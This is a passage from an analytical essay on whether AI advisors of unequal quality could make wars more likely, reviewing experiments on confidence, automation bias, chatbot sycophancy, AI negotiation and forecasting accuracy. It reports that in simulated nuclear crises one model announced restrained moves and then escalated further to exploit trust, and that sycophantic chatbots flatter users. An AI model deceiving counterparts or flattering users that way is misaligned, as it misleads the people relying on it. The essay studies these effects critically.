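Three selected cases cannot show how common these failures are. They are well known because something went wrong, and historians have little to write about when analysts correctly predict that nothing will happen. Secrecy may also hide many other errors. The American review of the war scare, for example, stayed classified for 25 years. The people who reveal such episodes also have reasons to make them sound serious. Gordievsky was a defector whose importance grew with the danger he described, and CNN's sources were critical of how the Pentagon was introducing AI.

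Estimating how often errors occur requires a count of the occasions when one was possible. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater provided something like this for the American missile-warning system in 1980, when they reported that it had generated about 150 serious false alarms and thousands of minor ones in eighteen months. None led to war, so one frightening alarm would have been a poor basis for estimating the risk of war per alarm.

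No comparable count is public for AI-assisted intelligence reports. One false report that reached an armed boarding team would suggest a rare failure if American analysts sent out 10,000 such reports in the spring of 2026, but a serious defect in the process if they sent out 50. One of CNN's sources said chatbots had produced similar falsehoods elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, but did not say how many had reached commanders.

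## Experiments with people: confidence, advice and the choice to attack

Case histories cannot show what the same government would have done with less confidence or better advice. Experiments come closer, because researchers can give many people the same problem and change one thing at a time. The experiments in this section test parts of the process separately: whether confident people attack more, when people follow a machine's advice, whether a chatbot raises their confidence more than their accuracy, and why rivals who have read the same facts fail to agree. None of them sets two people with unequal AI advisors against each other.

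### Confident players and attacks

In 2006 Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and others published the results of a war game in which 200 people played the leaders of countries in a dispute. Each player predicted their final rank among the 200. Unbiased predictions would have averaged about 100th, but players who launched unprovoked attacks predicted an average rank of about 60th, and those who avoided war about 75th. The players who predicted the highest ranks for themselves tended to finish with the lowest.

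The two groups were only 15 places apart, and the researchers did not control how confident anyone was. Someone who enjoys a fight might expect to win and also attack, without the expectation causing the attack. Players may also have attacked because they were trying to win a game.

To get closer to real decisions, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012), in *Dead Certain*, asked 130 male students in California to respond as president to three written crises: a hijacked airliner, a Taliban resurgence in Afghanistan, and a possible coup against a socialist leader in Latin America. For each, they chose between some form of concession, negotiation and force, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely their choice was to succeed. They chose force about a third of the time. Students who made more aggressive choices were more confident, but the link was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.19, where 1 would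 be a perfect match. In the hijacking, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

Aggression was associated only with confidence in the particular plan, which an advisor can change, and not with general optimism.

Republicans were both more confident and more aggressive than Democrats, so politics explains part of the link between confidence and aggression, though confidence still mattered after Johnson and colleagues adjusted for ideology. It is harder to tell whether confidence led students to choose force or the reverse, since people may need to feel surer before they choose a risky option. Johnson and colleagues reject this second explanation, partly because Republicans were usually more confident than Democrats who had chosen the same option, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The crises were also fictional, so nobody could tell whether a confident student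 was overconfident.

### When people follow a machine

Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a system's advice despite good evidence that it works. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a suggestion and could change their answer. The suggestion came at random from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and was right or wrong at random. Some participants were told that the source had been tested extensively, others that testing was still under way.

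People changed their answer 23 percent of the time. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after AI advice in about 20 percent of cases. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overrate AI and that more knowledge corrects this. However, the differences are small, and the result for the most knowledgeable people rests on little data, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, because people also switch when good advice helps them correct a mistake.

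A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were also under 26 and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice in an easy round, where participants could see enough to check it, the public followed it about 18 percent of the time and the cadets about 8 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, skill and views of AI.

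The cadets also switched almost twice as often when they believed the source was well tested, while the young people in the public sample ignored this information. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behavior as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more is reasonable, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A government that buys an advisor because of the supplier's test results could also end up trusting a description that doesn't reflect how good the advice is.

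Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is probably too high, because the count seems to include cadets who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues meant to count only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their 516 cadet trials are about as many as all the easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 easy rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions ≈ 524).

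Rejecting good advice can be deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew, according to Kahn and colleagues, overrode a combat system that had identified the aircraft correctly. If leaders often reject good advice, a large gap between rivals' advisors will affect their decisions less than its size suggests.

The remaining errors of a better advisor may also be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The aircraft task could not show this, because participants never learned how often the AI had been right. It also could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alarm. Israel's mistake in 1973 was closer to an error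 of omission.

### More accurate, more certain, or both?

A language model discusses the question, gives reasons and can adapt to the user, whereas an aircraft identifier gives one answer. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger, Peter Park, Ezra Karger and colleagues tested whether consulting a language model improves people's forecasts. They asked 991 people six questions about future events. One group could consult a model instructed to reason like an expert forecaster, and another a model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened before. A control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

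Both of the stronger assistants improved accuracy by about a quarter compared with the control group. When the researchers left out one unusual question of the six, the well-instructed assistant improved accuracy by roughly 40 percent and the badly instructed one by less than 30. This is the best experimental evidence that a language model can make its user's forecasts more accurate. But a single question changed the comparison between the two assistants, and the questions had answers that arrived soon and that no rival was trying to hide.

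Users may not know how much AI has helped them. In *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser* (2026), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with the help of a chatbot. They scored about three points better than people who had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. A second study with 452 people gave similar results. People also misjudge their scores on such tests without AI, so the chatbot may not have caused the whole error. Participants who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately, which is hard to reconcile with Horowitz and Kahn's curve. Knowing about AI may help people doubt an algorithm's suggestion, but not an answer they have worked out with it.

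An error of four points in 20 is 0.2, the whole margin for error in the bargaining example where war costs each side 0.1. If two leaders were each that overoptimistic, there would be no settlement that both preferred to war. Scores on a logic test are not chances of victory, but the comparison shows that errors common in a laboratory would be large enough to prevent a settlement.

A sycophantic model agrees with users or praises them regardless of the facts. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots that either validated or challenged their opinions. Brief conversations with the validating chatbots left people with more extreme views and more certain of them, while conversations with the challenging ones had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the validating chatbots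 and considered them unbiased, but saw the challenging ones as highly biased.

The increase in certainty came mainly from a one-sided choice of facts rather than from praise. An advisor with a dry, professional tone could therefore have the same effect if it selected evidence to suit the question, as it might when a leader asks "How can we win?"

Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives, a flattering model made users more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Users also trusted it more and rated its answers as better. These quarrels were between friends and relatives, and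 the other party was absent, but willingness to make up is closer to a leader's choice between settlement and war than a logic test score is.

The Cipher Brief's opinion essay *The Next Battlefield Is Perception, Not Territory* predicts the same effect inside governments, with analysts growing more certain when AI output keeps matching what they already assume about an enemy's weakness. The essay offers no data, and the chatbot experiments lasted minutes, while an intelligence service forms a view over months.

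### The same file, two predictions

Political scientists explain some wars by mutual optimism, and economists and lawyers have studied something similar in lawsuits. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 49 pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident. One student played the injured plaintiff, suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Each privately predicted what a real judge, who had read the same file, had awarded, and earned a reward for a close guess. They then had 30 minutes to settle, making sealed offers every five minutes. Each failure to agree cost both of them $5,000 in pretend legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. Results counted toward their course grades.

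In the ordinary version, the plaintiffs' predictions were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants', and 35 percent of the pairs failed to settle. In the other version, the students first read that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then listed the weaknesses in theirs. The average gap between predictions was only $4,676, and 4 percent of the pairs failed to settle. The exercise might have made students more agreeable as well as more realistic, but the result is strong evidence that biased predictions were preventing settlements.

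Optimism alone does not explain every failure to settle. The pairs that never settled were $41,800 apart on average. At the first exchange of offers, settling would have saved a pair $60,000 in future fees, so both sides should have preferred some settlements to waiting for the judge. By the third exchange, settling could save only $40,000, which left a pair that far apart with no bargaining range. In an international crisis, too, costs that both sides have already incurred, such as those of mobilising, no longer give them a reason to settle.

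Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of the evidence. In a 1995 experiment with the same lawsuit, they and their colleagues told some students their side only after they had read the file. Six percent of the pairs who learned their side afterward failed to settle, compared with 28 percent of the pairs who knew it beforehand.

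Much therefore depends on how each side uses its AI advisor. If both sides gave the same neutral system the same file, its forecast could bring their predictions together, though the side that disliked the forecast might dismiss it as biased, as the users in Rathje's study did. A system that builds the best case for the side it serves would probably push the predictions apart. Leaders could ask their advisors to list the weaknesses in their own position, or to assess a dispute before being told which side is asking. The second would be difficult with real states, since any capable model would recognise them.

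The published experiment did not test unequal advisors, because either both students in a pair listed their weaknesses or neither did. If the two sides were equally biased and only one had an advisor that removed its bias, the average difference would fall from about $21,800 to about $10,900, so even a one-sided improvement should make a settlement easier. This assumes that both sides have the same information, and it would not hold if the better advisor found facts that the other side did not have.

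### From better advice to higher demands

For unequal advisors to cause war through overconfidence, several things have to happen in sequence. The experiments support them to very different degrees.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An advisor raises its user's confidence more than accuracy | Chatbot users overrated their test scores, and flattering chatbots made people surer, but forecasting assistants also improved accuracy | Suggested |
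| The user underrates the rival's advisor | No direct experiment | Untested |
| Each side's overoptimistic expectations prevent a deal | Babcock and colleagues reduced failures to settle by reducing the bias | Shown in a mock lawsuit |
| Greater confidence leads to attack | Confidence and aggression went together in two studies, but the researchers did not vary confidence | Suggested |

Earlier work by Babcock and colleagues gives an indirect hint about the second step. Telling people about the bias did not reduce it. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. A leader warned that AI advisors cause overconfidence might likewise apply the warning only to the enemy's advisors.

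The second step could be dangerous without the first, as it was in the single-demand game when A was unaware of B's better advisor.

Researchers could test much of this by repeating the lawsuit experiment with AI advisors, giving them to neither side, both sides, or one side, with or without the other's knowledge. They would need about 325 pairs in each group to detect a rise in failed settlements from 25 to 35 percent. That is far more than the 49 pairs in the original study, but researchers could easily recruit that many online. Including a hidden fact that only one advisor could find would make the experiment more like a conflict involving military secrets.

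### Students, cadets and leaders

Leaders differ from these participants in age, experience and the stakes they face. They also decide over days, with a staff. Horowitz and Kahn point out that identifying an aircraft in seconds is a job for junior personnel. Their results therefore apply more to the analyst who used a chatbot to read a Chinese ship's manifest than to a president who reads the resulting report.

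The cadets' results suggest that training may help, but the cadets had chosen a military career and been selected by the army, so training may not explain the difference between them and the public. The public also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widely familiar, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed it. The cadets were about 23 years old, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with officers later in their careers.

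Professional experience does not seem to remove self-serving bias. Babcock and colleagues cite evidence of it among experienced trial lawyers and negotiators of teachers' contracts. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* lists several studies that link failed settlements to optimism on both sides of a legal dispute. Babcock and colleagues argue that negotiators would have to lose many cases before they blamed their own judgement instead of unfair judges. Most leaders fight few wars, so they have even less chance to learn this way.

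A staff may not correct a leader's bias either. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), Joshua Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were about as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish choices, whether or not one member was in charge. Their groups were strangers, however, whereas a real staff includes specialists who may know the enemy well. It also includes people whose careers depend on the leader, and they may write the questions for the AI.

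Kahn and colleagues warn that if an organisation instructs personnel, through its standing procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, even unbiased people will follow bad advice. They suggest testing this in experiments with teams.

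## Experiments with AI agents of unequal strength

Researchers have not yet given two leaders AI advisors of different quality, but several have had AI agents of different quality negotiate with each other. Unlike advisors, these agents make offers and accept or refuse deals themselves. The experiments show fairly clearly that a stronger agent often gets a larger share. The risk of war depends more on whether talks fail more often when one side is stronger, since a state that accepts a bad deal is still at peace.

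### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco, each with $100 to spend. In December 2025 Claude briefly interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy. An agent for each person then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system, and nobody could intervene once trading began.

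The company ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees didn't know about this difference. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to swap the goods.

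In the mixed markets, people with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These gaps are large relative to the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one market, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference.

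The employees hardly seemed to notice the difference between the agents. They rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the results of their Opus market higher and 11 ranked those of their Haiku market higher.

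Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on prices. Fairness ratings can average near 4 even when individual deals were unfair in opposite directions. The ranking test was also too small to be reliable. Even if 70 percent of people really preferred what the stronger agent got them, a sample of 28 would show a statistically significant majority only about half the time.

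The company calls the project a pilot with self-selected participants. They were colleagues trading small items, and some asked their agents to be nice. The price gap may also be overestimated, because only completed deals have prices and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities. A participant whose agent failed to make a deal just kept an item such as an old bike, so the experiment is weak evidence of what happens when failure does serious harm.

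### Do talks fail more often?

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models bargain over real products, from electronics to houses. The seller knew the wholesale cost and the buyer had a fixed budget. When buying from DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers, three weaker models paid 1 to 2 percent more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when it bought from a copy of itself. When selling to DeepSeek-R1, they received 7 to 14 percent less. Among six versions of the Qwen2.5 model, the larger ones generally got better prices in both roles.

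These price comparisons use only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, so they exclude failed talks. The rate of completed deals, reported separately, had no simple link with model strength. OpenAI's o3 was best overall at moving prices in its favour, but as a seller it closed fewer deals than average at every budget level. GPT-4.1 combined good margins with a good rate of agreement. Some weak models closed many deals because they gave too much away, and the smallest Qwen model in the main test accepted prices above its budget in almost 12 percent of cases. Zhu and colleagues do not report whether unequal pairs failed to agree more often than equal ones.

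*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) uses a setup closer to the bargaining models of war, because one side has private information. A buyer and a seller negotiate a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. They have ten rounds to agree, and both get nothing if they fail. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba first bargained against copies of themselves. The strongest models agreed every time, the middle group 99.9 percent of the time and the weakest 96.8 percent. Profits also rose with ability.

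Buyers with high demand sometimes used their private information by posing as low-demand buyers to get better terms, much as states hide or exaggerate their strength. But this mostly lengthened the bargaining, which took about three rounds on average, while game theory predicts one or two.

In 480 further negotiations, Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini, and every pair reached agreement. As the buyer, GPT-5-mini got 35 percent of the joint gains, while GPT-5.2 got 52 percent in the same role. In another 1,440 negotiations they paired the best models of the three companies with each other, and again every pair agreed. This resembles a rivalry between states that use national systems, since Alibaba is Chinese and the other two companies are American. The division of gains depended on which models were paired as well as on their ability. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got about two-thirds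 of the gains as a buyer, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, though highly capable, got only 27 percent as a seller.

The agents' shares depended more on what they were told about delay than on which model they used. Each negotiation had set rates at which a deal lost value for each side. These rates accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in shares in the main experiment, and model strength accounted for 8 percent. A leader's instructions about how long to hold out could likewise matter more than a modest gap in strength between advisors.

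The weakest models' high rate of agreement is partly misleading. They were told to refuse any deal that would lose money, but one side lost money in about 19 percent of their deals. The strongest models made no such deals. If a human had reviewed each deal and rejected the losing ones, agreement among the weakest models would have fallen from 96.8 to about 78 percent. A leader with an AI advisor can reject deals in this way, so a weak advisor might cause more breakdowns than a weak agent with full authority, though a rejection need not end the talks.

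Holding out for a better price can also lead to fewer deals. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation test that includes newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7, found that agents that conceded quickly reached deals fast but got less. GLM 5.1 took a larger share as a seller than as a buyer, but it reached agreement about 10 percentage points less often. Claude Opus 4.7's share rose slightly more when it was the seller, and its agreement rate fell by only about 3 points. Better bargaining may therefore reduce but not eliminate the risk of making a tough demand.

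Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, doubt that better models bargain better. They had four OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house, with a seller who would accept no less than $225,000 and a buyer who would pay no more than $235,000. People settled near the middle of that range, while the models often settled at one edge. Giving one side a better alternative to a deal or less time pressure had no consistent effect. But all four models were small, and each bargained only with a copy of itself. Liang and Xu tested a much wider range of ability and found a clear gain from greater ability.

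### Knowing what the other side wants

An advisor might tell a leader which issues a rival cares about most. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) tested whether agents can use such knowledge. They had two copies of one model negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery and warranty. They gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to neither agent, to one, or to both, and ran each version 100 times.

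The agents understood the lists, but having one did not reliably help them. A buyer with a list gained almost nothing. On a scale where 0 is as bad as walking away and 1 is ideal, the seller averaged 0.446 when neither side had a list. When only the seller had one, its average fell to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The seller used the list to give the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return.

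Talks also failed more often when only the seller had the list (22 percent) than when neither side had one (13 percent) or only the buyer did (12 percent). The nine-point increase over talks without lists may be due to chance. With 100 negotiations in each group, it is not quite statistically significant, and when Cosentino and colleagues reran the version without lists for another experiment, only 5 percent of talks failed.

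Formal models in which unequal knowledge leads to war assume that the informed side acts on what it knows. This experiment suggests that an AI system may describe a rival accurately and still recommend poor offers. The experiment mainly used one model, although the researchers repeated it with another. A human negotiator might have used the same list better. The agents also learned only what the other side preferred, whereas the danger in the single-demand game comes from knowing who would win a war.

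### Simulated nuclear crises

Failed talks in these experiments never lead to violence, but *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) made conflict part of the game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

On every turn, each model assessed the crisis, forecast its rival's next move, announced its intended action, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, with options from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Whichever side escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Occasionally an accident turned a nuclear-level move into a more extreme one, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

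These agents made decisions for the state instead of advising a human leader who could reject a reckless plan. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. This is partly because the rules rewarded escalation and offered no settlement that both sides could sign. The 95 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often real crises would turn nuclear, or to how the models would advise a president.

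The games are more informative about how the models judged one another. Claude forecast its rivals' moves best, missing by an average of 85 points on an escalation scale that ran up to 1,000, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. Claude also learned to exploit trust. It did what it had announced 84 percent of the time in minor moves, but usually went further than announced in more serious ones. Its rivals did not adjust, although they could see its record. GPT-5.2 was so consistently restrained in games without a deadline that the others learned they could push it safely. It lost all four of those games against other models, while Claude won all six of its own. Better forecasting probably helped the more aggressive side press harder in these games.

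Deadlines reversed this. When the game had a fixed last turn, GPT-5.2 won six of eight games and Claude only two of six. GPT-5.2's typical peak of escalation rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900, a level above an explicit threat of strategic nuclear attack. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. Twice, just before a game ended in all-out nuclear war, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of backing down. In both games GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of escalation, which the accident rule raised to all-out war.

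An advisor that learned a rival's habits in quiet years could make the same mistake once the rival faced a last chance. But Payne cannot be sure the deadlines caused the change, because the games with deadlines also had different plots, including a regime fighting for survival. Twenty-one games are also too few for precise comparisons.

The games do not show that unequal players are more dangerous than equal ones. The models' readiness to escalate seems to have mattered more than whether they were evenly matched. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and finished by turn 7.

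### From a worse deal to a war

The bargaining experiments differ in what they made unequal, but in none of them was failure a real alternative to a deal.

| Experiment | What was unequal | Failed talks | Result of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model | Weaker agents made about two fewer deals per person | Owners kept their goods and money |
| Zhu and colleagues | Model | No comparison of equal and unequal pairs | No sale |
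| Liang and Xu | Model, within one company | None in 480 | Both sides got nothing |
| Liang and Xu | Model, between companies | None in 1,440 | Both sides got nothing |
| Cosentino and colleagues | Knowledge of the other side's priorities | 12 or 22 percent, against 13 percent with no lists | Each side got the value of its worst possible contract |

Unlike the agents in Liang and Xu's experiment, a state may expect to get something by fighting, as B does in the single-demand game when A is weak. The agents got nothing without a deal, so even a small share of the gains was better. The 1,920 agreements between unequal agents show that a difference in skill does not by itself make talks fail, but they do not show what would happen if a better-informed agent knew that it would do well in a war.

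Researchers could test this directly by having language models play the single-demand game. If the agents failed to agree, each would receive what it could expect from a war, and only one of them would know A's true chance of winning. The same models could then play with both agents or neither knowing that chance, and a weaker model could take either side. Such games seem inexpensive to run, since Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations in total.

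People in Project Deal seemed unable to notice their losses. This also matters for preventive war, because a state cannot start a war to stop a decline it does not see. If the losses are of territory or weapons, each bad settlement also weakens A. In the two-prize example, A attacked because it foresaw that its chance of winning would fall from 0.7 to 0.3. If A discovers the trend only after its chance has fallen to 0.5, then 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7, which is below the threshold of 1, so A does better to accept peace.

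Leaders may react less calmly than this. If a government learned that its rival's AI had outbargained it for years, it might repudiate the old settlements and refuse new ones, and its public might demand that it recover its losses. The discovery could be sudden, for example if a newer model re-examined records of past talks. Governments have staff who compare settlements, so they may notice sooner than employees selling old bikes. Anthropic told participants about the difference between the markets only after they had completed the survey, so the survey could not measure how they felt once they knew.

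## Measuring an advisor whose forecasts take years to resolve

Anthropic needed only a week to show that one bargaining agent was better than another, because its agents made many deals and every deal had a price. A government that asks an AI advisor whether a rival's regime will last the decade, or whether an invasion would succeed, may wait years to learn whether that one forecast was right. Until then it has little basis for judging how far to trust the advisor, or whether a rival has a better one.

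### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90 percent forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and an advisor that always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) notes that a low score alone does not show how much a forecaster has worked out about each question.

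Suppose three advisors forecast the same ten border crises, two of which end in war. The first gives every crisis a 20 percent chance of war. The second gives 50 percent to four crises, including the two that end in war, and 0 percent to the other six. The third picks out the same four crises but gives them 90 percent.

| Advisor | Calibration error | Credit for telling cases apart | Brier score |
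|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 50 percent for four, 0 for six | 0 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 90 percent for four, 0 for six | 0.064 | 0.06 | 0.164 |

The Brier score starts from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which depends only on how often war happened. Calibration error raises the score, and discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart, lowers it. The first two advisors are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps a leader decide which crisis to prepare for. The third discriminates as well as the second, but its overconfidence cancels the whole benefit to its score.

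Overconfidence is easier to correct than poor discrimination. A leader who had the third advisor's record could read its 90 percent as 50. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of studies by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that this kind of adjustment improved AI systems' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The adjustment can't give discrimination to an advisor that lacks it, and it requires a record of answered questions, which a government worried about war doesn't have.

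Average Brier scores also give little weight to rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 about events with a 5 percent chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event but guesses on the coin tosses scores about 0.125. Another who cannot tell which rare events will happen but does somewhat better than guessing on the coin tosses scores about 0.10. The second appears more accurate, but a leader worried about surprise attack would want the first.

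### How many questions it takes

To compare two advisors, a tester can give both the same questions and take the difference between their Brier scores on each. Let the true average difference be 0.02 and the standard deviation of the differences 0.15. The number of questions needed is then

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.02² ≈ 440.

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference between equal advisors to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a true difference of 0.01 would take four times as many questions as detecting one of 0.02. On ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, the gap between GPT-4.5 and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, was 0.02 in October 2025.

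The number is large because chance accounts for most of the score on any one forecast. If the true chance of an event is 30 percent and an advisor forecasts 40 percent, its expected score is 0.22. Chance accounts for 0.21 of that and the advisor's error for only 0.01.

Schub found 44 occasions over 24 years, from the Eisenhower administration through the Ford administration, when the United States could have used force. At that rate, 440 would take 240 years. Larger differences in accuracy take less time to detect. Telling an advisor that is right two times in three from one that is right five times in six, a difference that mattered in the single-demand game, would take about 100 crises if their errors were unrelated, or more than fifty years at the American rate.

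Asking many questions about each crisis helps less than it seems to, because the answers depend on one another. With 20 questions per crisis and a correlation of 0.2 between the score differences within each crisis, a tester would need about 2,100 questions, compared with 440 if the differences were independent. Paleka and colleagues describe how this dependence can reward overconfidence. Many questions about 2025 depended on who won the 2024 American election, so a system that treated one result as certain had an even chance of an excellent score. The top score among many systems is therefore likely to reflect luck as well as skill.

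### Short-range questions and the state of the contest

Testers get more questions by asking about events weeks or months away. On those questions, the best AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters.

ForecastBench takes half its questions from prediction markets and half from data series such as share prices. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the test, and its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) ranks a system from the company Cassi AI first. The difference between that system and the superforecasters could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), as could the differences between the superforecasters and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

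Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The human forecasts all date from July 2024, and the forecasters worked largely alone, with little of the discussion and updating that superforecasters normally rely on. The Institute itself warned that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

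Forecasters can also score well by copying market prices. ForecastBench shows participants the market price for each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it after correction for the number of tests. On a scale where always answering 50 percent earns 50 points, submitting the price earns about 71. The benchmark's baseline models, which have no access to news, earned about 68 with the price and 51.5 without it. Most questions that a leader asks in secret, such as whether a rival would accept a particular offer, have no market price to copy.

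AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended on 5 September 2026, the first time an AI system had won. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in Hindustan Times, reports that the winner's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. But the cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and *AI forecasting in 2026* had warned that results in earlier cups could be noise because the samples were small.

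Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points a question, far too little to rule out chance. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in the spring of 2026. But four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

These contests suggest that commercial models alone would give one government only a modest, temporary lead on such questions. The Metaculus synthesis estimates that good scaffolding, the software that organises a model's research and combines its answers, improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models. Access to information matters more. In one live test, removing a system's ability to search made its Brier score 3.6 times worse. A government with better intelligence could presumably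 gain a larger advantage than one with a newer model.

Even a large contest cannot reliably rank the best forecasting bots. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions. The top ten bots' average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, but the typical confidence interval was about 8.5 points wide.

The main weakness of short-range questions is that they may measure a different skill. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest horizons. Paleka and colleagues found that half of ForecastBench's 6,402 questions came from a database of armed conflict, but these follow a few templates, such as whether violence in a region will increase over a set period. An advisor could do well on them without being able to predict whether a government would fight for a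 province.

Good short-range scores may also fail to settle long-range disagreements. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together superforecasters and subject experts, and the experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 several times higher than the superforecasters did. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them equally accurate overall, so their scores give no reason to prefer either group's estimate for 2100.

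### Forecasts over decades

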